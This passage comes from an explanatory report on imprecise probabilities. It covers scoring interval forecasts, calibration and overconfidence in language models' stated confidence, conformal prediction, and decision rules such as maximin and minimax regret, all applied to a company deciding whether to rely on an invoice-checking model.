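Combining sources can break this connection. If the two experts' remainders are treated as ignorance and their triplets are read as bounds, the probability of bad training is above 0.15 and above 0.20. A probability of 0.25 satisfies both bounds but is lower than the combined Belief of 0.32. The rule calculates the probability that at least one of two independent pieces of evidence is sound, which is 1 − 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.32. The choices in the table above therefore rely on the assumption that the combined figures are bounds, which may not hold.

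Smets (2000) attributes most of the confusion about Dempster-Shafer theory to several different models sharing the name. Belief is a lower probability in only one of them. A company that asks experts for Belief and Plausibility should therefore tell them which meaning it intends.

### Why interval forecasts are hard to score

Forecasters who give single probabilities can be paid in a way that rewards honesty. The Brier score, for example, is a penalty equal to the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. An expert who believes the probability is 0.2 expects a penalty of 0.16 for saying 0.2, and a larger one for saying anything else. A score with this property is called strictly proper.

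In 2012, Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane proved that no strictly proper score exists for imprecise forecasts. Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025) reach a similar result in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*. They show that if an honest report must never score worse than another under any probability the expert considers possible, every forecast must receive the same score. For example, an expert who honestly answers "0 to 1" must score at least as well as with "0.2" if the probability is 0.2, and at least as well as with "0.7" if it is 0.7. But an expert who believes the probability is exactly 0.2 must score at least as well with "0.2" as with "0 to 1". The wide answer must therefore tie with the exact one at every probability, which is possible only if all answers score the same.

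In *Scoring imprecise credences*, Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler extend the impossibility result to Dempster-Shafer functions. They also show that any measure of accuracy meeting a few reasonable conditions must score an interval as if it were a single number inside it. If that number is the midpoint, "0 to 1" gets the same score as "0.5". They do not take this as a reason to abandon intervals, because in their view an interval's width reflects the quality of the evidence, which is separate from accuracy.

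In practice, an expert can avoid being shown wrong by giving wide intervals. Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, calls a set of forecasts calibrated if they add up to the number of events that happen. The natural extension to intervals is that this number lies between the sum of the lower ends and the sum of the upper ends. An expert who gives each of 50 models a 10 to 30 per cent chance of bad training is calibrated if between 5 and 15 turn out to have been badly trained, but one who always answers "0 to 100 per cent" is calibrated whatever happens.

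Singh and colleagues propose paying the expert a share of what the decision-maker earns by acting on the forecast. If the expert knows that the decision-maker always uses the midpoint, "10 to 30 per cent" and "20 per cent" earn the expert the same amount. So the decision-maker announces several possible ways of weighting the interval, with a probability for each, and picks one at random after the expert has answered. Under certain conditions, honesty is then the expert's only best strategy. But the method distinguishes intervals only by the actions the decision-maker would take at their ends. The invoice company has only two actions, and it would keep the staff check at any value in "12 to 20 per cent" or "15 to 30 per cent", so it could not tell these two answers apart.

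Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, in *Elicitation for sets of probabilities and distributions*, ask which single forecasts an expert would be willing to submit for scoring. If the expert accepts every forecast that is best under at least one probability in their set of probabilities, the accepted forecasts match the set exactly. But an expert who wants to limit the worst expected penalty under the Brier score forecasts 0.5 whenever their probability interval contains 0.5, so the intervals 0.1 to 0.9 and 0.4 to 0.6 produce the same forecast.

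In *Scoring Rules and Calibration for Imprecise Probabilities*, Fröhlich and Williamson (2024) argue that an interval can be evaluated only in relation to data and a decision. By that standard, a very wide interval has a cost even if it can never be wrong. A cautious company told that the chance of bad training is "0 to 100 per cent" would keep its staff check, and would give up $9 on every invoice if training had gone well.

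## Uncertainty attached to a single answer, and what people do with it

Tests and expert opinions describe a model's work as a whole, but the company acts on one invoice at a time. Many models attach a confidence figure to each answer. If the company could trust that figure, it could approve an invoice without checking it whenever the figure was above the company's reliance threshold of 95 per cent.

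Such a figure can make a model worth using even when its overall reliability is too low. Suppose a model marks four invoices in five "99 per cent" and the rest "75 per cent", and both figures are accurate. Its overall reliability is 0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.942, so the company would lose an average of $1.60 per invoice if it approved everything unchecked. If it approved only the invoices marked 99 per cent, it would gain an average of $8 on each. But if only 93 per cent of those approvals were right, it would lose an average of $4 on each.

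### Calibration

A model is calibrated if, at every level of confidence it states, its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, 99 per cent of the approvals it marks 99 per cent are right. The stated confidence is itself an output, so the company has to test it by grouping past approvals by confidence and counting how many in each group were correct. Each group needs its own test, so to show that approvals marked 99 per cent meet the threshold, the company would need 59 approvals with that mark, all correct.

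Calibration alone does not make a confidence figure useful. Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification*, points out that a predictor can ignore the details of each case and still be calibrated. If a model is right on 96 per cent of invoices and reports 96 per cent confidence on every one, its confidence is accurate but does not help find the mistakes.

Confidence ratings can be badly calibrated and still separate right answers from wrong ones perfectly. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) describes someone who gives every correct answer a confidence of 100 per cent and every wrong one 99 per cent. A company that had compared such ratings with past results could approve everything marked 100 and check everything marked 99.

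Servajean and Servajean measured this ability to separate right from wrong answers in GPT-5 and two other models, using simple two-way judgements such as whether a sentence is positive or negative. A model that finds a task easy also has better information for judging its own answers, so they measured how much of the available information the confidence ratings reflected. Every model scored between 0.5 and 1 on every task, where 1 means all of the available information. The scores varied with the task, so a good result on one kind of work is weak evidence about another.

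ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, asked 15 models 200 four-choice questions, with a probability for each answer. They used the Brier score, on which someone who guesses at random and always says 25 per cent expects a penalty of 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, at 0.103, and five of the 15 models did worse than the random guesser. One human volunteer, with internet access and a minute for each question, scored 0.105.

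The Brier score depends on accuracy as well as calibration, so it does not show whether answers given with 98 per cent confidence are right 98 per cent of the time. The random guesser is perfectly calibrated but has a poor score. Claude Opus 4.6 had the joint best score even though it was underconfident on all four types of question. ffrench-Constant and colleagues also warn that a stated probability may partly reflect how the model follows the prompt's instructions rather than its actual uncertainty.

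A check can expose some bad confidence figures without any known answers. The probabilities of four options, only one of which can be right, should add up to 100 per cent. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found average totals of about 135 to 243 per cent, depending on the method, when the model rated an answer supplied by the user, and about 198 to 315 per cent when the answer appeared as the model's own. The company could ask its model how likely an invoice is to be correct and, in a separate session, how likely it is to be wrong. If the two figures add up to 150 per cent, at least one is far too high.

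### How often models' stated intervals contain the truth

A model can also give a range for an unknown quantity and the probability that the range contains the true value. Several research groups have counted how often such ranges contain the true value. *LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) used order-of-magnitude puzzles, such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (Hobor, Brcic and colleagues, 2026) asked for population statistics, such as the percentage of Germans who are extremely conscientious. *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) used 1,000 questions about future figures and let the models search a collection of news articles. *CausalDS* (2026) tested estimates of cause and effect in data-science tasks.

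| Source | Stated probability | Share of ranges that contained the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Epstein and colleagues | 99% | about 65% on average |
| Hobor and colleagues | 95% | 9 to 44%, depending on the model and its settings |
| *CausalDS* | 95% | 46% for GPT-6 Astra |
| Qin and Andriushchenko | 90% | 61.5 to 79.1%, depending on the model |

In all of these studies, the ranges contained the truth far less often than their stated probabilities implied. Asking for a higher probability did not always help. In the tests by Epstein and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini's 90 per cent ranges contained the truth 63 per cent of the time, and its 99 per cent ranges did so 64 per cent of the time.

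Epstein and colleagues suggest that a model behaves as if each answer draws on only a slice of the possibilities. If the slice holds 65 per cent of the probability, even a range that covers the whole slice will miss the truth 35 per cent of the time. If they are right, and the slice moves at random from one answer to the next, users could recover the missing possibilities by asking the same question many times and taking a range from near the lowest bound given to near the highest. This would not correct a mistake that the model makes every time.

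Evidence on whether longer reasoning helps is mixed. Hobor and colleagues found that it widened the ranges but did not make them contain the truth significantly more often. Qin and Andriushchenko found that it usually helped. For Claude Opus 4.5, the share of ranges that contained the truth rose from 65 to 73 per cent. They also found that most models' ranges contained the truth more than 80 per cent of the time when the answer was between 1 and 10, but less than 65 per cent when it was above 100,000.

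Some ranges are wide but still miss the true value. *Algorithmic Blindness in Large Language Models* (2026) tested how well eight models could predict the performance of various algorithms. The predicted ranges were 8 to 27 times as wide as the actual confidence intervals, but seven of the eight models did worse than ranges chosen at random, which succeeded 36.5 per cent of the time. Hobor and colleagues found a similar bias in health questions, where the models' typical estimate was 18 per cent and the typical true figure was about 40 per cent.

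These questions are harder than reading an invoice, and most of the models are no longer the newest. But the shortfall varies so much between tasks that the company would have to measure it on its own invoices, rather than correct its model's figures by a fixed amount taken from another study.

### Asking a model for lower and upper probabilities

A single confidence figure cannot show why a model is unsure. A model asked which country hosted the 2019 Cricket World Cup might give England and Wales a probability of one half each because they hosted it together, or because the model lacks the information to choose between them. *Verbalizing LLM's Higher-order Uncertainty via Imprecise Probabilities* (Yang, Muandet and colleagues, 2026) tries to separate these cases. It calls uncertainty first-order if it comes from the question itself, for example because the question has several right answers.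 All other uncertainty is second-order, and more information could reduce it.

First-order uncertainty is measured by prompting the model to set a price for a bet on each possible answer. Each bet pays $1 if its answer is correct, and the prices must add up to exactly $1. A program checks the total and prompts the model again if the total is wrong. The score is the entropy of the prices, which is zero if one answer has a price of $1 and highest if all prices are equal.

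For second-order uncertainty, the prompt asks for a lower and an upper probability for each answer. The lower one is the smallest probability that the model considers plausible, and the upper one is the largest that it considers defensible. The lower probabilities must not add up to more than 1, and the score is the amount left over:

1 − (sum of the lower probabilities).

If the model gives England and Wales lower probabilities of 0.5 each, the score is 0, so all the uncertainty comes from the question. If it gives them 0.1 each, the score is 0.8, because the lower probabilities add up to only 0.2. The upper probabilities do not affect this score.

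Yang and colleagues first tested the prompts on a puzzle that let them control both kinds of uncertainty. They showed GPT-5-mini examples of words changed by a hidden rule, which moved each letter 13 places along the alphabet and then put the last letter first, so that APPLE became RNCCY. Giving the model more examples increased its knowledge of the rule. The researchers also put random letters of the changed words in lower case and accepted any mixture of cases as correct, so more random lower case meant more possible correct answers.

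As the researchers added more random lower case, the betting score rose and the interval score stayed roughly level. As they added examples, up to 80, the model made fewer mistakes and the interval score fell too. Asking the model an ordinary confidence question did not reveal this improvement.

They then tested GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary questions, 200 at a time. The measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one, so guessing gives 0.5. These are the results for questions with one right answer:

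| Model and questions | Ordinary confidence | Lower and upper probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, MMLU-Pro (exam questions) | 0.859 | 0.862 |
| GPT-5, AmbigQA (factual questions) | 0.776 | 0.771 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, MMLU-Pro | 0.733 | 0.786 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, AmbigQA | 0.669 | 0.713 |

The betting prompt clearly helped with Gemini 2.5 Pro but made almost no difference with GPT-5. It cost about as much to run as the ordinary question. It was also the best of the methods tested at picking out questions with more than one right answer.

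AUROC measures only how well the scores rank right answers above wrong ones. The company needs to know whether answers marked "0.90 to 0.99" are right between 90 and 99 per cent of the time, which AUROC does not show. The model produces the lower probability just as it produces its ordinary confidence, so the company would have to compare both with past results before treating the lower probability as a bound.

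### Robustness quantification

Another approach measures how wrong a model's probabilities could be before its answer changed, rather than how wrong they are. *Robustness quantification* (2025) developed this for classifiers, which sort cases into classes such as "genuine" and "false". The approach needs a classifier that gives a probability to every combination of a class and a set of features, such as a false invoice from a new supplier.

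The calculation mixes P with some other distribution Q, to give (1 − ε)P + εQ. Here ε is the share of the mixture that comes from Q, and Q can be anything. An answer's robustness is the largest ε for which no choice of Q would change it. The most damaging Q puts all its probability on cases with exactly these features that belong to the runner-up class. If Δ is the probability of the features together with the predicted class, minus their probability together with the runner-up, the answer changes when (1 − ε)Δ = ε. The robustness is therefore

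ε = Δ / (1 + Δ).

Suppose a classifier assigns each of two invoices a 98 per cent probability of being genuine. One is of a type that makes up 10 per cent of all invoices, and the other is of a type that makes up 0.1 per cent.

| Type of invoice | Δ | Robustness |
|---|---|---|
| common | 0.098 − 0.002 = 0.096 | 8.8% |
| rare | 0.00098 − 0.00002 = 0.00096 | 0.1% |

The classifier's confidence is the same, but a far smaller error in its model of the world would reverse its answer for the rare type.

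The company would need a stricter version, because an approval stops being worthwhile when the probability falls below 95 per cent, long before "false" becomes the more likely class. For the common type, mixing in only about 0.3 per cent of the worst possible Q lowers the probability from 98 to 95 per cent.

*Robustness Quantification* (De Bock, 2025) presents the method as an answer to the standard complaint that the size of a set of probabilities is arbitrary. The method finds the size at which the answer changes, so nobody has to choose one. It also needs no information about how later cases will differ from the training data.

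Detavernier and De Bock (2026), in *Robustness Quantification and Uncertainty Quantification*, compared two robustness measures with six measures of uncertainty on 14 datasets. They ranked each classifier's predictions by each measure, discarded them starting with the least trustworthy, and averaged the accuracy of those that remained. The formula above did poorly. A version that distorts each of the classifier's internal probabilities separately was the best measure on six datasets for one type of classifier and on seven for another. When they trained the first type on only 50 cases and corrupted a fifth of the feature values, this version was best on nine.

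Those experiments used small tables of data and classifiers much simpler than a language model. *Local Robustness Quantification for Naive Bayes Classifiers and Generative Forests* (Detavernier and De Bock, 2026) extends the method to other kinds of distortion, but still only for those two types of classifier. Robustness also only ranks answers, so the company would still have to find out how often approvals with a robustness of 5 per cent are right.

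### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns a model's confidence figures into a prediction set, a list of answers that contains the right one with a chosen frequency, even if the model is not calibrated. Vladimir Vovk, Alex Gammerman and Glenn Shafer described the method in a 2005 book.

Suppose the model matches each invoice to one of the company's open purchase orders and gives each order a probability. For each invoice, the company wants a list of candidate orders that includes the right one 90 per cent of the time.

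1. Take some past invoices that the model did not train on and whose right orders are known. Here there are nine.
2. Score each one by 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right order. A high score means that the model did badly. The scores, in order, are 0.02, 0.04, 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.15, 0.30, 0.55 and 0.85.
3. Multiply the chosen frequency by one more than the number of invoices, and round up if necessary. This gives 0.9 × 10 = 9, so the cutoff is the ninth score, 0.85.
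4. For a new invoice, list every order whose score would be no higher than the cutoff. These are the orders with a probability of at least 0.15.

| New invoice | Probabilities of the possible orders | Orders on the list |
|---|---|---|
| clear | 0.92, 0.05, 0.03 | 1 |
| less clear | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 2 |
| hard | 0.30, 0.25, 0.20, 0.16, 0.09 | 4 |

As with the earlier limits based on past forecast errors, a new invoice that is like the nine past invoices has at least a nine in ten chance of scoring no higher than the highest of them. For a 95 per cent chance, the company would need at least 19 past invoices. With fewer, step 3 requires a score beyond the end of the list, and the only safe prediction set contains every order.

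The same idea can widen ranges that are too narrow. Hobor and colleagues score each past question by the distance between the model's estimate and the truth, divided by the width of the model's range. If this gives a cutoff of 1.8, and the model then estimates 40 per cent with a range of 35 to 45, the width is 10, so the corrected range is 40 ± 18, or 22 to 58 per cent. Most of their corrected ranges came close to containing the truth 95 per cent of the time, and Epstein and colleagues had similar success with a related method. However, the corrected ranges may be too wide to be of much use.

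### What the guarantee covers

The list is guaranteed to contain the right answer with probability at least 90 per cent, provided the new case and the past cases are exchangeable, meaning they were equally likely to have arrived in any order. A change in suppliers would break this condition, and so would a fraudster who adapts false bills to the model. The right answer must also be among the possible answers, so the company would have to include "no matching order" for false bills.

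The 90 per cent is an average over all new cases, and the rate for some kinds of invoice could be much lower. If nine invoices in ten are printed and their lists contain the right order 99 per cent of the time, the lists for handwritten invoices could contain it only 9 per cent of the time and the average would still be 90 per cent (0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.09 = 0.90). Lists with only one order on them may also be right much less than 90 per cent of the time, if longer lists are nearly always right. Before approving every invoice with a one-item list, the company would have to count how often such lists had been right in the past.

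It is also an average over the sets of past cases the company might have drawn. If all nine happened to be fairly easy, the cutoff would be too strict. There is about a 13 per cent chance (0.8⁹) that lists based on nine invoices would contain the right order less than 80 per cent of the time. Using more past cases reduces this risk.

Hard cases give long lists because, when the model cannot tell the answers apart, the method can only include the right one often enough by adding more answers. *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026) applied the method to multiple-choice medical questions, again aiming to include the right answer 90 per cent of the time. On the English questions, the lists from the model Qwen kept between 56 and 68 per cent of the options on average. On the Arabic ones, those from another model, Jais, kept between 86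 and 92 per cent. Someone picking options at random would need to list 90 per cent of them to include the right answer that often, so the lists from Jais ruled out almost nothing, though they contained the right answer about as often as intended.

The company can still use a long list as a sign that a person needs to look at the invoice. Simeone shows that prediction sets suit someone who wants a result they can count on with a chosen probability and therefore chooses by the worst case on the list. Someone who wants the best average result needs the probability of each possible answer.

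### What people do with the information

Researchers who study how people use AI advice distinguish over-reliance, which is accepting wrong advice, from under-reliance, which is rejecting right advice. Most experiments also report accuracy, which counts the two mistakes equally. But for the invoice company, accepting one wrong approval costs as much as sending 19 correct ones to the staff, so a warning that prevented one case of over-reliance would be worth having even if it caused 18 cases of under-reliance.

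A prediction set gives people a list of candidate answers, and the list's length indicates how hard the case is. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024) tested whether the varying length matters. One group did a difficult classification task without help, another saw lists of a fixed length, and a third saw conformal lists, which are longer for harder cases. Both kinds of list came from the same model and contained the right answer equally often, so a difference between those two groups could not come from one kind of list being right more often. The researchers registered their plan in advance and concluded that conformal sets improve people's decisions.

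In *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) are more doubtful about how useful the sets are in general. A guarantee about the average case does not fit easily with the goals of someone deciding about one case, and the benefit depends on how people use the list. If three employees saw the same four possible orders, one might compare them all, another might pick the first, and the third might ignore the list, so their results would differ even though the guarantee is the same.

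Evidence on other ways of showing uncertainty is also mixed. *Yes, No, Maybe So* (Dreslin and Baweja, 2025) reviews several experiments for the US Department of Energy. Schaekermann and colleagues (2020) gave experts an AI assistant that flagged cases on which experts were likely to disagree and presented arguments for each answer. The experts reviewed more of those cases, but how accurately they corrected the assistant depended on how relevant its arguments were. Siegling (2020) found that people lost less trust after an AI system's mistake if the system had disclosed its uncertainty. That could reduce under-reliance, but it could also make people too forgiving of a poor system.

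How uncertainty is expressed also matters. Dhami and colleagues (2025) showed intelligence analysts probabilities in words and in pictures. The analysts responded slightly more to differences in the words than in the pictures, but responded inconsistently to both. An employee may therefore treat "very likely correct" differently from one invoice to the next, even if the model uses the phrase consistently.

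*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured over-reliance or under-reliance directly. Changes meant to help people rely on AI appropriately, such as adding explanations, had a positive effect in seven studies, a negative effect in five and no clear effect in six. Twenty of the studies used novices, and seven simulated the AI system. The results are therefore a weak guide to how trained accounts staff would behave, and the company would do better to run a trial with its own employees.

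None of the individual experiments described here varied how precisely people knew an AI system's accuracy. Schaekermann and colleagues did study "ambiguous" cases, but by that they meant cases on which experts disagree. To test ambiguity in Ellsberg's sense, researchers could tell one group that a model is right 95.5 per cent of the time and another that it is right between 92 and 99 per cent of the time, then give both groups the same invoices and the same advice. If the second group accepted less of the advice, the difference would show how much the missing information changes people's reliance, because the midpoint of the range is also 95.5 per cent.

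## Rules that turn an interval into a choice

If the model's reliability is between 0.90 and 0.99, an unchecked approval is worth between a $10 loss and an $8 gain on average, and the full staff check is worth zero. The main decision rules give different answers because the reliability interval extends to both sides of the 0.95 threshold. If it lay entirely on one side, they would all give the same answer.

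| Rule | What the company compares | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Worst case | lowest values: −$10 and $0 | keep the staff check |
| Best case | highest values: $8 and $0 | rely on the model |
| Hurwicz | a weighted average of −$10 and $8, and $0 | rely if the worst case has a weight below 0.44 |
| Midpoint | value at 0.945: −$1, and $0 | keep the staff check |
| Minimax regret, all or nothing | largest shortfalls: $10 and $8 | keep the staff check |
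| Minimax regret, split allowed | largest shortfall for each possible split | rely on 44% of invoices |
| Maximality and E-admissibility | values at every reliability in the interval | either option is allowed |

All these rules use the same interval and the same payoffs, so they differ only in how a person should act when information is missing.

### The worst-case rule

A person following the worst-case rule finds each option's lowest expected value over the set of probabilities and chooses the option for which that value is highest. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1989) gave the rule its standard foundation in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*. They proved that anyone whose preferences meet certain conditions acts as though they had a set of probabilities and followed this rule.

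Two of the conditions separate this theory from Savage's. The first, uncertainty aversion, means that mixing two equally good bets never makes a person worse off. Someone who is indifferent between betting on red and betting on black in Ellsberg's Urn I may prefer to let a fair coin pick the colour, because the chance of winning is then exactly one half whatever the urn contains. The second, certainty-independence, means that a person's preference between two bets does not change when both are mixed with the same fixed payment. Standard theories require the preference to stay the same when both are mixed with any other bet.

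The rule accounts for the choices Ellsberg found. In the 90-ball urn, the lowest expected value is $33 for the bet on red and $0 for the bet on black, so a person following the rule bets on red. For the other pair of bets, it is $33 for red or yellow and $67 for black or yellow, so the same person bets on black or yellow.

The main attraction of the rule is that, as long as the true probability is in the set, the expected result is no worse than the value on which the person based the choice. *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (Troffaes, 2018) compares the rule to playing against an opponent who picks whichever probability is worst for the person. Usually no such opponent exists, but fraudsters would push the invoice model's reliability towards the low end.

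One objection is that the rule is too cautious. If the interval were 0.949 to 0.999, the company could lose at most 20 cents an invoice by relying on the model and gain as much as $9.80, but under the rule it would still check every invoice. One reply is that the set of probabilities in Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem comes from a person's choices and need not include every probability the evidence allows, so a bolder person has a smaller set. This defends the theorem, but the company still has to decide how small its own set should be.

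Another objection concerns choices made in stages. Bradley's *How to Choose Among Choice Functions* gives an example with a fair die and a coin of completely unknown bias. If the die lands odd, the player gets whichever of two bets they chose. Bet c pays £10 on heads and nothing on tails, and bet d pays £2 on heads and £8 on tails. If the die lands even, the player gets nothing on heads and £6 on tails, whichever bet they chose.

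| When the player chooses | Lowest expected value of c | Lowest expected value of d | Worst-case choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| before the die lands | £3 | £1 | c |
| after it lands odd | £0 | £2 | d |

The player therefore plans to take c and then wants to switch to d, although the choice makes a difference only if the die lands odd. *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*, by Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, connects such reversals to the rule's violation of the independence condition in standard theories. Bradley adds that people who violate that condition will sometimes pay to avoid free information. The usual defence is to choose a plan at the start and keep to it. The company could do this by setting its approval policy for a whole quarter, though it would then have to ignore its later preferences.

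### When the worst case should decide

An older version of the rule, usually called maximin, compares worst outcomes instead of worst expected values. It would have the company reject even a model it knew to be right 99.9 per cent of the time, because one wrong payment is worse than one staff check. The two versions agree when a person knows nothing about the probabilities.

The philosopher John Rawls thought that maximin was reasonable only in special circumstances, and described three features that make it so:

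1. The person has no reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
2. They care little about what they might gain beyond the minimum that the rule guarantees.
3. The other options could have outcomes that they could hardly accept.

Stephen Gardiner used these conditions in 2006 to defend a version of the precautionary principle. In Gardiner's example, option A leads to either $100 or being shot, and option B leads to either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Most people would take B if they had no idea of the probabilities. Gardiner added that the threat has to be realistic, since otherwise any imaginable disaster could rule out any option.

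The invoice company meets the first condition only in part, because it has an interval. It fails the other two, since it would like the $8 and could survive the $10 loss. Rawls's argument therefore gives it little reason to choose by the worst case. The argument would be much stronger if the staff check cost almost nothing and the model could release a payment large enough to bankrupt the company.

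The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has examined this defence of maximin as a guide to regulating new technologies, including AI. One objection is that the conditions make the rule trivial, because everyone agrees that people should avoid a possible catastrophe if they give up almost nothing by doing so. In real disputes, precautions require large sacrifices. Sunstein points out that eliminating the worst-case scenarios associated with AI would also mean losing extraordinary gains in money, health and safety.

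Maximin also becomes more expensive to follow as the number of hazards grows. A society might face 20 possible catastrophes of unknown probability and 20 lesser but still very bad hazards, some with a 90 per cent chance of happening. If it follows maximin, it may spend everything on the catastrophes and have nothing left for harms that are almost certain.

Sunstein finds the complaint that maximin requires infinite aversion to risk less persuasive. Maximin is meant for cases without known probabilities, so it does not tell anyone to refuse a one-in-a-million chance of disaster whatever the benefit, which does seem unreasonable. The complaint is somewhat more persuasive when people know a range. If the probability of a disaster is between 0.02 and 0.05 per cent, maximin still requires them to act as though it were certain to happen. The worst-case rule for sets of probabilities avoids this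 by having them use 0.05 per cent.

Sunstein also accepts that complete ignorance is rare in regulation, and concludes that the use of maximin should be weighed case by case. Maximin is most attractive when one option's worst outcome is far worse than the other's and avoiding it does not require giving up much. If two options have the same worst outcome but one has a much better best outcome, people should choose that one. For advanced AI, Rawls's second condition is the hardest to meet, because the people who expect the largest dangers often expect very large benefits too.

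### Weighing the two ends

Under the best-case rule, the opposite of the worst-case rule, a person takes the option whose highest expected value is largest. The company would therefore rely on the model for the possible $8. This rule is just as one-sided, because the company would rely on any model whose interval reached even slightly above 0.95, however low the other end was.

In 1951, the economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed combining the two. If w is the weight on the worst case, relying is worth

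−10w + 8(1 − w) = 8 − 18w dollars.

This is above zero when w is below 8/18, or about 0.44. The rule lets a person be cautious without ignoring the possible gain, but the person still has to choose the weight. For this choice, a weight of w has the same effect as assuming a reliability of 0.99 − 0.09w, so a company that could not justify a single reliability may find it no easier to justify a single weight. Defenders of the rule can reply that the weight expresses how cautious the company wants to be, which its managers are entitled to decide, while the reliability is a fact about the model. The company could also use the same weight for every decision, which would at least make its choices consistent.

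Using the midpoint is the same as choosing a weight of one half. People often justify it by treating every value in the interval as equally likely when they have no reason to favour any of them, but the result depends on what they treat as equally likely. If every reliability from 0.90 to 0.99 is equally likely, the average is 0.945 and relying loses $1. The same interval is an error rate from 1 to 10 per cent, and someone might instead think the rate as likely to be between 1 and 3.2 per cent as between 3.2 and 10, because it roughly triples across each range. If they spread the probability evenly on a logarithmic scale in this way, the average error rate is 3.9 per cent and relying gains about $2.18.

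### Minimax regret

In 1951 Savage proposed another rule, minimax regret, under which a person picks the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. An option's regret is how much less it is worth than the best available option, given the true probability. If the company relies on the model and its reliability turns out to be 0.90, the regret is $10 an invoice. If it keeps the check and the reliability is 0.99, the regret is the $8 an invoice it could have gained. The largest possible regret is smaller with the check, so under this rule the company keeps it.

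With only two options, the regret rule always leads to the same choice as the midpoint, because the possible loss is larger than the possible gain exactly when the midpoint is below the threshold. The company can therefore use the regret rule to justify acting on the midpoint without treating it as the best guess.

The answer changes if the company can split its invoices. Suppose it approves a randomly chosen share x unchecked. Its regret per invoice is then $10x at a reliability of 0.90 and $8(1 − x) at 0.99. The maximum regret is smallest when these are equal, at x = 8/18, or about 44 per cent, where both are $4.44. Over 10,000 invoices, the maximum regret is about $44,400, compared with $80,000 if the company checks everything and $100,000 if it checks nothing. The economist Charles Manski has recommended similar splits for medical treatments whose relative merits are unclear, because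 diversifying limits the harm from a wrong choice. The worst-case rule never leads to a split here, because every invoice approved unchecked lowers the worst result.

The standard objection is that adding an option nobody wants can change the choice. Bradley compares this kind of inconsistency to that of a diner who picks chicken from a menu of fish, steak and chicken, hears that the fish has run out, and switches to steak. Suppose the company can also let the model pay each bill the same day. Early-payment discounts raise the gain on a correct approval to $16, but the company can no longer recall a wrong payment, so the loss rises to $384.

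| Option | Value at 0.90 | Value at 0.99 | Largest regret with two options | Largest regret with three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| keep the staff check | $0 | $0 | $8 | $12 |
| rely on the model | −$10 | $8 | $10 | $10 |
| rely and pay the same day | −$24 | $12 | not offered | $24 |

With two options, the company keeps the check. When same-day payment is added as a third, the company rejects it but switches to relying on the model. Defenders of the rule reply that regret measures how much a person has missed, which depends on the available options. That reply is reasonable if the company would seriously consider same-day payment. But someone who wants the company to rely on the model can easily manipulate the choice by adding a reckless proposal to the list.

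### Maximality and E-admissibility

The rules so far nearly always select one option, even for someone who knows nothing. Two other rules only remove options that the evidence counts against. Under maximality, which Peter Walley defended, a person rejects an option only if one particular alternative has a higher expected value under every probability in the set. Under Isaac Levi's E-admissibility, a person keeps an option only if it is best under at least one probability in the set.

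With two options, these rules always agree. Relying on the model is better if its reliability is 0.99 and checking is better if it is 0.90, so the rules all allow the company to do either. With three options, the rules can disagree. Suppose an outside service offers to approve a random half of the invoices unchecked and have staff check the rest, charging $1 for every invoice the company receives.

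| Reliability | Full staff check | Outside service | Rely on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | $0 | −$6 | −$10 |
| 0.95 | $0 | −$1 | $0 |
| 0.99 | $0 | $3 | $8 |

The service is not the best option at any reliability in the interval, so E-admissibility rules it out. Maximality still allows it, because it beats relying on the model at a reliability of 0.90 and beats checking at 0.99, so neither alternative is better across the whole interval.

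This seems to favour E-admissibility, because the company could split the invoices itself and be $1 better off at every reliability. Once that free split is one of the options, maximality rejects the service too. Schervish and colleagues cite Walley's general result that the two rules permit the same choices when people can mix their options freely and the set of probabilities includes its end points. Bradley, who prefers maximality, finds it odd to reject an option because of mixtures that are not available. If the company's software allowed only the three options in the table, the company could not use the better split.

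Troffaes compares several rules on a larger example, a coin whose probability of heads is between 28 and 70 per cent. Here are the six options, with the midpoint and regret rules added to the comparison.

| Option | Pays on heads | Pays on tails | Expected value | Rules that allow it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 1.12 to 2.80 | maximality, E-admissibility |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 1.20 to 2.88 | best case, maximality, E-admissibility |
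| 3 | 3 | 2 | 2.28 to 2.70 | midpoint, maximality, E-admissibility |
| 4 | 0.5 | 3 | 1.25 to 2.30 | none |
| 5 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 | worst case, minimax regret, maximality |
| 6 | 4.1 | −0.3 | 0.93 to 2.78 | none |

Option 5 is the choice under both the worst-case rule and minimax regret, even though it is not the best option at any probability. Someone who picked option 2 with 20 per cent probability and option 3 otherwise would expect 2.40 whatever the coin's bias.

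Option 4 is easy to eliminate because its highest value, 2.30, is below option 5's guaranteed 2.35. Troffaes recommends removing such options first, since this takes far fewer calculations than comparing every pair. Option 6 remains after that step, but option 1 has a higher value than option 6 at every probability in the range.

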